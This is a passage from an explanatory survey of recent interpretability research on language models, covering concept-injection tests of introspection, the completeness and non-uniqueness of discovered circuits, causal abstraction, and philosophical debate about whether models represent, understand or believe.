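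*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another experiment, in which Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as *bread*, into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the forced word, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the forced word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to base its answer on a record of what it was about to write, which an experimenter can falsify.

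### How models detect an injection

Researchers have since found similar effects in open models, where they can look for the circuit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which detected 39 per cent of injections with no false alarms. Its circuit resembles the one that handles unfamiliar names in Haiku. Both give a negative answer by default, and other features have to switch that default off.

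The "gate" features in this circuit promote the answer *No*. A very large number of earlier features suppress the gates, each when activity is pushed far enough in a particular direction. Switching off the gates' response to the injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The model names the injected concept using mostly different features in later layers.

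Gemma's base version, which has had no training as an assistant, reported injections about equally often whether or not there had been one. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on the better answers alone. Training also seems to suppress this ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity that controls refusals raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent.

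In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to rely on stored activity when it answered. The model rarely reported these concepts, although its middle layers contained signs of detection. Macar and colleagues report that an accurate explanation of how introspection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained to identify injected concepts and learned to identify ones it hadn't met in training.

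Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided yes-or-no questions by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and asking the model for the position, with "none" as another option. Three models from different families were right in 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials on average. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The models also reported injections that hadn't happened. In one version of the task, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time.

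Zou and colleagues found about 32 attention heads in each model that influence whether it reports a position, and one or two later heads that help select the position. They then combined the first group's output from a run with an injection at one position with the second group's output from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the second group's run. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much for detection in Gemma, but their task didn't require the model to report a position.

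### Is detecting a disturbance introspection?

Singh and colleagues doubt that these experiments show models monitoring their own states. In Lindsey's design, "someone has changed my activity" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so they added a third kind of trial, in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. Neither model could reliably tell them apart from real injections, even with a separate answer for each.

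This shows that these models' reports don't specifically track interventions, but it doesn't clearly rule out introspection. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal activity, and as Singh and colleagues concede, a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing what caused them. Zou and colleagues go further and count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access, provided the report doesn't just translate the anomaly directly into words.

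The disagreement is mostly about Lindsey's fourth condition. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. Gemma's circuit is more elaborate, since it responds to changes in many directions, but it still works like a large set of alarms connected to one default answer, as an anomaly detector would. Lindsey didn't claim to have shown directly that the fourth condition holds.

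Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026) found that locating an injection may also require less than it seems to. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal activity on one of nine sentences, then trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the model's activity just before it answered, a task on which chance accuracy is 11.1 per cent.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
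|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even a network with random weights passes on a trace of where the change was, so a model needs only to learn to read an existing signal. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the same signal. The model's accuracy was also only 37.7 per cent when the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The base model succeeded at this task without any assistant training, unlike the base models that Macar and colleagues asked only whether they detected an injection.

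Models also fail to report some states that affect them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where the model formed its answer. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking elicited more reports than matched controls did, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

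None of these experiments tests whether a model can report how it reached an answer. To test this, a researcher could replace the representation of "Texas" with that of "California" inside a model answering the question about Dallas, then ask which state it had used. The model should answer California if it reports its own computation, and Texas if it reconstructs a likely explanation from the question. The researcher would have to hide the answer *Sacramento* from the model, since it could otherwise infer California from its own output.

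### People also misreport their reasoning

A natural reply is that people also misreport how they reach their answers. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes. We don't conclude from this that the participants had no reasons or beliefs. Likewise, Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 doesn't show that it has no method for adding, or that its method isn't reasoning.

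The reply is weaker as a defence of models' self-knowledge, because people's failures to explain their own thinking aren't evidence that models can explain theirs. People can often report the steps of a sum they work through deliberately, even if they can't explain how they recognise a face. Haiku completes 36 + 59 in one forward pass, so recognising a face may be the fairer comparison. But the invented cosine was a written step in a longer solution, and a person who had guessed it would normally know they had guessed.

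A better comparison would test whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could work out. The evidence is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on the same information. Singh and colleagues reply that such a model could be simulating its own response without representing anything about its internal state. Song and colleagues found that a model's statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

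*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that models can sometimes describe rules they have learned but were never told, but that accurate descriptions alone don't establish introspection. Some psychologists and philosophers think people also learn much about their own minds through the inferences they use to understand others. If they are right, people and models differ less than it first appears, but researchers would still need to check a model's explanation of its answer against the computation that produced it.

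## How complete are the known circuits, and could others explain the same behaviour?

Nearly every known circuit explains how a model chooses a single token or ends a single line. Most of the models studied are also small or old. GPT-2 small, from 2019, is still the standard test case because it is the only model that all the main circuit-finding programs support, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have also studied open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic has made attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. In newer Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues swapped individual concepts, which tests one step of a computation but does not trace the rest.

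### What the known circuits leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues useful insight into roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Much of what a graph shows is uninformative. When the model adds two numbers, many of the active features indicate only that the prompt is about numbers, and many others make numbers in general more likely as output. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it computes a particular sum, such as 95.

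The graphs don't explain attention patterns or whatever falls into error nodes. The amount in error nodes varies from prompt to prompt. As one indication of its size, the replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer model, without error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

Some checks on these graphs are weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the model's activity at set values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers must agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't force to agree with the graph.

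By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. None of the circuits described here explains how a model does that. The closest study, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026), traced circuits in transformers (about 416 million parameters) that predict the next step of a toy proof. In a typical task, the model has proofs of *p* and of *q* and must prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". A research proof takes thousands of forward passes, and a circuit for one of them wouldn't show how the model found the argument.

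Incomplete coverage mainly weakens general claims. The graphs for Dallas and for the rabbit couplet show that a model sometimes uses intermediate steps or plans, which refutes the claim that it never does. But they can't show that the cognitive or the algorithmic description fits most of what the model does. The gaps don't support the heuristic description either, because the untraced prompts could involve any kind of mechanism.

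### Two paths to one output

A circuit can also pass the standard tests and still be the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the circuit is A alone, and tests this by setting B to 0. The output still equals X for both inputs, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. But by the same test, B alone is also perfectly faithful, and so are A and B together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the correct answer, and leaves a tie between A and B. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so preferring simpler explanations cannot break the tie.

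Forcing one unit to a value does distinguish them. The table shows the output of the full network and what each proposed circuit predicts.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small would also expose the error, because knocking out A disables the circuit "A alone" but not the full network. Researchers can easily try every intervention on two units, but in a language model, which paths are redundant can depend on the text, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rival circuits.

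### Counting every explanation in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

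The researchers found more than one answer at each of the four points where an explanation could have been unique:

- **The circuit.** 85 different parts of the network each computed XOR perfectly on their own.
- **Its interpretation.** On average, the neurons of each such circuit fitted about 536 different assignments of logical steps.
- **The algorithm.** The researchers tried two procedures for XOR, and the network matched both of them perfectly under intervention.
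- **The algorithm's location.** The two procedures fitted the network in 159 places altogether.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four functions.

These two trends make it hard to predict what happens in a language model, which is much larger but also has to use the same weights for a huge number of tasks. The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations.

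Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use whichever explanation works, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. But it does matter for choosing between descriptions of a model, because if a compact algorithm and a collection of narrow rules both fit the same network under the same tests, those tests can't show which description is right.

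### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, mainly on the task of picking the recipient in sentences about Mary and John. Their program learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. They then run it again with a penalty for reusing the connections in the first circuit.

This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. On the other benchmark tasks, the pairs of circuits shared between 5 and 11 per cent of their combined connections. When the researchers ran 20 searches on the names task, only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits.

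If a model fails at a task after a circuit is removed, that doesn't show that no other circuit can do the task. With either circuit in the first pair removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46 per cent of the time, even though it still contained more than nine-tenths of the other circuit's connections. By the usual test, each circuit therefore looks like the whole mechanism.

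The result depends partly on a lenient standard. Chen and colleagues counted a circuit as correct if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if the size of the gap differed from the model's. With a different program, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their connections when the program optimised for the task alone, and 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every token. A stricter standard leaves much less room for circuits to differ, but two circuits that meet it can still differ in most of their connections.

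Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of a name it attends to. Because nothing feeds its queries and keys in this circuit, the head presumably attends evenly to the whole sentence, so it lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once. That would usually give the right answer, but in the full model the head mostly lowers the right name's score. If this explanation is correct, a search can find a circuit that works by a method the model doesn't use.

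The three connections also complicate the claim that the task has no essential core. Removing any one of them from the full model left it at least 99.8 per cent accurate, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. Searches that excluded all three found good circuits only after the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names.

These results weaken the algorithmic description most, because it predicts that intermediate results have identifiable locations. They also weaken claims that a particular set of rules of thumb explains a behaviour, since another set might explain it equally well. But an experiment that changes an intermediate result in the full model, such as replacing Texas with California, doesn't depend on having found the only circuit.

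### How much depends on the method?

Researchers can get conflicting circuits without trying to. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about GPT-2 small on the names task. Mahale's motive was that the EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to ablate connections and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly used.

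Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the behaviour is located in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5 per cent) was that it is located in the late layers. The choice of how to score circuits had the most influence, but even when it was held fixed, 59.4 per cent of pairs disagreed.

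Much of the disagreement was about the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they used, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. So the programs do find real structure, but not reliably enough for two analysts using them to agree on a circuit.

One objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. Mahale replies that they don't succeed on the same sentences. Once we allow for how often each circuit is right, their agreement is close to chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This reply is less convincing for small circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time, so they hardly explain the behaviour. Agreement was nearly as low among the largest circuits, which were about 95 per cent accurate,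 but those make few mistakes to compare. The study also covers only one model and one task.

### Different wordings, different circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of instability, only one of which seems to be a serious problem.

The circuits researchers find change when they draw a new sample of similar sentences, partly because connections are scored imprecisely. The leading method changes the input in small steps, from a sentence that needs a plural verb to one that needs a singular verb, and averages how sensitive the output is to each connection along the way. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the connection's activity changes during it. Their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from the leading method, and often more.

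A circuit's score can also vary a lot from one sentence to the next. For one sentence, the error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. This is mostly because the score divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so it becomes very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. If the full model shifts a probability by 0.001 and the circuit shifts it by 0.021, the error is 20, although the two differ by only 0.02.

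The circuit found for a behaviour can change when a sentence is rephrased. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups. They saw similar dependence on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. One circuit promoted plural verbs in one sentence but singular verbs when they applied it to another.

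Each of these circuits may be correct for its own template, so they aren't rival explanations as A and B are. Similarly, in Rai and colleagues' box experiments, the circuit depended on an object's place in a list. This variation is evidence against the algorithmic description, under which the same few components should handle different inputs. It is also harder to attribute beliefs, in the cognitive sense, to a model if the circuit behind an answer changes with the wording. The variation favours the heuristic description, at least in these small models, because a large set of narrow rules should produce it.

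Wu and colleagues also connect the use of separate circuits to compression. If one procedure is enough for a task, a model with a separate circuit for each template has a longer description than it needs. This weakens the claim that training leads a model to the shortest rules behind its text. It doesn't affect measurements of how well whole models compress text, because those don't depend on which circuit the model uses. Training with most weights forced to zero made the circuits for different templates overlap more, but circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so it didn't clearly help.

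### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the two match well enough. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds *a* and *b* to get *S*, then adds *c*. The researcher runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, then on 5, 1 and 7, where *S* is 6. If the researcher copies the activity thought to represent *S* from the second run into the first, the answer should change from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer is its interchange-intervention accuracy.

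The activity for *S* may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use a reversible map $\phi$ to reorganise the activity $h$ into two parts, $u$ for *S* and $v$ for everything else. The swap is then

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(u_{\text{second run}},\, v_{\text{first run}}).$$

In most studies $\phi$ is linear, which means choosing directions in the activity. The theory doesn't require this, and some features seem to be curved.

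Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activity and that some activity produces each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activity and compute *S* itself. After the swap, the reverse map can supply whatever activity makes the network produce the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation done by the map.

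This also happens in practice. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the names task to Pythia models with random weights, with 100 per cent accuracy. They also found matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. But as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. So training does seem to make the algorithm easier to find, but a high score means little unless the researcher also reports how complicated the map was.

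This problem weakens the algorithmic and cognitive descriptions most, since both have to match activity to a named variable, such as a partial sum or a belief. It doesn't directly affect the experiments on heads in GPT-2 small or on the Othello board, which patched whole components or added vectors in fixed directions.

### Narrowing the choice

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof. The Othello research supports this restriction, because linear probes led to the simpler and better account of the board, with discs labelled "mine" and "yours". But the restriction could hide anything a model stores nonlinearly. Linear maps can also mislead. As Méloux and colleagues recount in the XOR paper, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the intervention changes the output through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily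 use.

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. The dead salmon in the other paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the photographs' emotional content. Méloux and colleagues tried the equivalent on the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for the location of places in Pythia-160M did better, clearly beating the random baseline in the final layers. This kind of comparison can expose an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't help us choose between A and B, because both are real.

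Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee of stability. They run a circuit-finding program on 1,000 random subsets of the example sentences and keep a connection only if it appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits. If each subset leaves out a proportion $p$ of the examples, and a connection must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, then adding, removing or replacing up to

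$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples won't change the decision, with 99.9 per cent confidence. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is only 1, but leaving out more examples can raise it to 59. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58 per cent fewer connections.

This deals with instability caused by the choice of examples. It doesn't cover different ablation or scoring methods, which caused much of the disagreement in Mahale's study, or new kinds of sentences that lie more than $r$ changes away. Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, because a program that always broke ties in favour of A would return A from every subset even if B were equally good.

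Requiring circuits to match connection by connection may be too strict, since two circuits could use different connections and still carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this without naming the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether one model's activity is as similar to the other model's as to that of its own variants, allowing for linear transformations. A score near 1 means the test can't tell the two models apart.

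Sun and Toneva first checked the method on hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the names task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models, but it isn't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components they could safely alter.

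Circuits can also overlap at a coarse level because of how their parts were selected, rather than because they share a mechanism. In Sheng and Fu's comparison of two versions of their proof-writing transformer, the circuits shared few connections but many attention heads. Their program kept the ten highest-scoring heads, but many heads had tied scores, and it broke the ties by the same fixed rule in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply.

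## Does a circuit settle whether cognitive terms apply to a model?

Even if researchers find the right circuit for a behaviour, rule out every rival explanation, and correctly predict the result of every intervention, people who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the model understands, believes or reasons. Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has checked, and part is about what the words mean.

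### When does an internal state represent something?

The least demanding account of representation is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are, and a network's activity represents its input. Even a firm sceptic can agree that language models have representations of this kind. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without requiring a cognitive system.

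Most philosophers ask for more. The stricter accounts that Millière and Buckner and Beckmann and Queloz discuss include four conditions:

- The state reliably carries information about the thing.
- It plays a causal role, so that changing it changes what the system does in a way that makes sense given what it supposedly represents.
- The system's success at a task depends on using that information.
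- It can be wrong.

The last condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent, is the hardest to meet. Suppose a frog has a neural state that flies usually cause but bees sometimes do. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to detect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) follows the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in requiring that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the test needn't include this requirement, because misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself.

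Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from part of the model's activity, and changing only that part to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. This test assumes that the function of that part of the activity is to track grammatical number, which neither the probe nor the intervention can establish.

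### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly meets the information condition. Its strongest values occur only for that bridge, so it is unlikely to be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

The feature also has a causal role, since amplifying it made the model claim to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also take this as evidence that the model exploits the feature, which is less certain. Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range shows what effects it can have, but not which tasks depend on it. A better test of the success condition would be to remove the feature and see whether the model fails questions about the bridge but still answers questions about other bridges correctly.

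Beckmann and Queloz say that the model's false claim about itself "evokes" the possibility of error, but the researchers caused this error by setting the feature. A more convincing example would be one where the model read about a similar red bridge in Lisbon, the feature became active without intervention, the model placed the bridge in San Francisco, and suppressing the feature corrected the answer.

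Even that result would leave open whether the feature is about the bridge itself or only about the kind of text in which people mention it. Millière and Buckner note that next-token prediction doesn't obviously give an internal state the function of tracking anything outside text. They also report Mollo and Millière's argument that later training can do so, because it selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers.

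If Mollo and Millière are right, two networks with identical circuits could represent different things because developers trained one only to predict text and trained the other to be accurate as well. Someone who studied only the circuits could not detect the difference.

### One network, two descriptions

There can also be more than one correct way to divide a network into states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One unit checks whether the first two inputs match, another whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two units have the same value.

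A different circuit gives the same output. Its unit $D_1$ also checks whether the first two inputs match, but $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No unit checks whether the last two inputs match, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree exactly when those inputs do. A researcher who treats "$D_1$ and $D_2$ agree" as a variable can therefore translate this circuit into the other one, and the translation correctly predicts the effects of interventions, provided the researcher translates the interventions too.

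So whether this circuit represents a match between the last two inputs depends on which variables the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for matching a network to a computation lead to too many claims about representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to expect a single true decomposition, and recommends judging each one by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That is sensible, but it means two researchers with different purposes could list different representations in the same network and both be right.

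### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common idea in epistemology that understanding something means seeing how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan plays basketball", and keeps track of facts that change, such as the position on an Othello board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that produces them. Their main example is the small network that learned to add modulo 113 using rotations. They don't include an induction head, because it applies a general procedure without connecting any facts.

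One advantage of this account is that researchers can check for understanding by looking for such connections in a model's circuits. But Beckmann and Queloz also think that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, vary greatly in reliability and seldom exchange information. For example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other circuits can override it when the content is implausible. A model is less likely to accept the valid inference from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" to "some apples are institutions" than an equally valid one about fruit.

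People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a model can understand something without earning the trust we would give a person who understood it. A sceptic could reply that the ability to override shortcuts is part of what understanding means. Both sides could agree about every circuit in the model and still disagree about whether understanding requires that ability.

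### Kelly's representational compression

Kelly thinks it is too early to ask whether models understand, because nobody has yet said what kind of system a language model is. A theory that did so would have to explain why learning to predict text produces such a rich set of features, how local circuits combine into the behaviour of the whole model, how internal representations relate to outputs, and why some structures appear suddenly during training.

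Kelly's candidate is "representational compression", the idea that a model compresses the distinctions and relations that language expresses, as well as the statistics of the words. Kelly supports this with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a system can cope with a varied environment only if its own internal states are comparably varied. Human language reflects an enormous variety of knowledge, so a model that predicts it well must have highly varied internal states.

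The argument shows less than it seems to. Block's imaginary machine, which stores every sensible conversation, would have plenty of internal variety but no compression. Kelly accepts that Ashby's principle doesn't determine which structures a model will develop. Kelly also accepts that the proposal only partly meets the first three requirements and doesn't adequately meet the fourth. It is also unclear what result would count against the proposal, since both a general circuit and a large set of rules could encode the distinctions in language.

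Kelly argues more usefully that a model that has lost the link between a claim and its evidence can still make the claim look well supported, and can even add a citation. Kelly therefore calls model outputs "epistemically ambiguous artifacts". That description seems right when a model answers from its weights. It applies less clearly when the source is in the prompt, because attention heads can then copy from the source.

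### The deflationary case

Deflationists say that the kind of functional structure circuits reveal falls short of understanding, belief or intention. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that phrases such as "just autocomplete" and talk of emergent minds each mistake one true feature of these systems for the whole. Lin also separates competence at tasks from agency. A careful deflationist can avoid such slogans, accept every circuit in the literature as evidence of competence, and still deny that the model believes or intends anything.

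For belief, Millière and Buckner report four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein. A belief-like state should mostly track the truth, cohere with the model's other belief-like states, be readable in the same way across topics, and guide what the model says. Levinstein and Herrmann found that popular probes for truth, when trained on a set of statements, did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something like a simple positive sentence.

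A probe's failure doesn't show that the model has no belief, because the probe may have found the wrong state. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark responded with better datasets and with interventions, which gave some evidence that the states they found influence outputs appropriately. Herrmann and Levinstein think a state can meet their conditions to varying degrees, so the term "belief" might partly apply to a particular model.

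Deflationists have a stronger case on intentions and desires. On Butlin's view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, a system that pursues a goal has a desire only if it also uses the goal in practical reasoning and has learned a coherent, integrated set of goals. Designers specify the goals of most agents built from language models, so those agents wouldn't qualify. The features for *rabbit* in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore don't show an intention in Butlin's sense, even though they show a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

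Another common deflationary argument is that models fail on small variations of tasks they seem to have mastered. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student who does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor should doubt that the student has learned arithmetic. But a failure can have other causes. A model may miscount the letter *r* in *strawberry* because it receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah.

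Circuits can help by showing why a model failed. When Llama 3.1 8B computes the right sum but then fails to turn it into a month, the failure doesn't show that the model can't add.

### The interpretivist case

Interpretivists such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson think that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, researchers don't need to find a circuit to say that a model has beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a strong version from Cappelen and Dever, who argue from our ordinary practice of saying that a model answered a question. On their account, answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are justified in attributing those too.

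Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on interpretivism. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, some of them judgments of how likely something was and others decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

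If the model has a belief about a case, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fixed for each prompt $j$. This means that a stronger belief always pushes the answer to a given prompt in the same direction.

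The researchers estimated $z$ from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for the belief instead of one made no detectable improvement. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate for an area and a style of instruction that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

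This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting how capable models make decisions of this kind. It is less clear whether the result shows that the models have beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder set that question aside. A machine like Block's could store consistent answers to all 16 prompts and do just as well on the test. An interpretivist could accept that the machine has beliefs, or reply that no machine of realistic size could store enough answers. Someone who shares Block's intuition will think the test leaves out what matters.

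Circuit researchers could narrow the disagreement by looking inside the model for a state that corresponds to $z$, changing it, and seeing whether all 16 outputs change together. If the outputs did change together, that state would be much closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. If each prompt used a separate state, the interpretivist could still speak of a belief, but the word would not refer to any single thing inside the model.

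### Does a mechanical explanation exclude a mental one?

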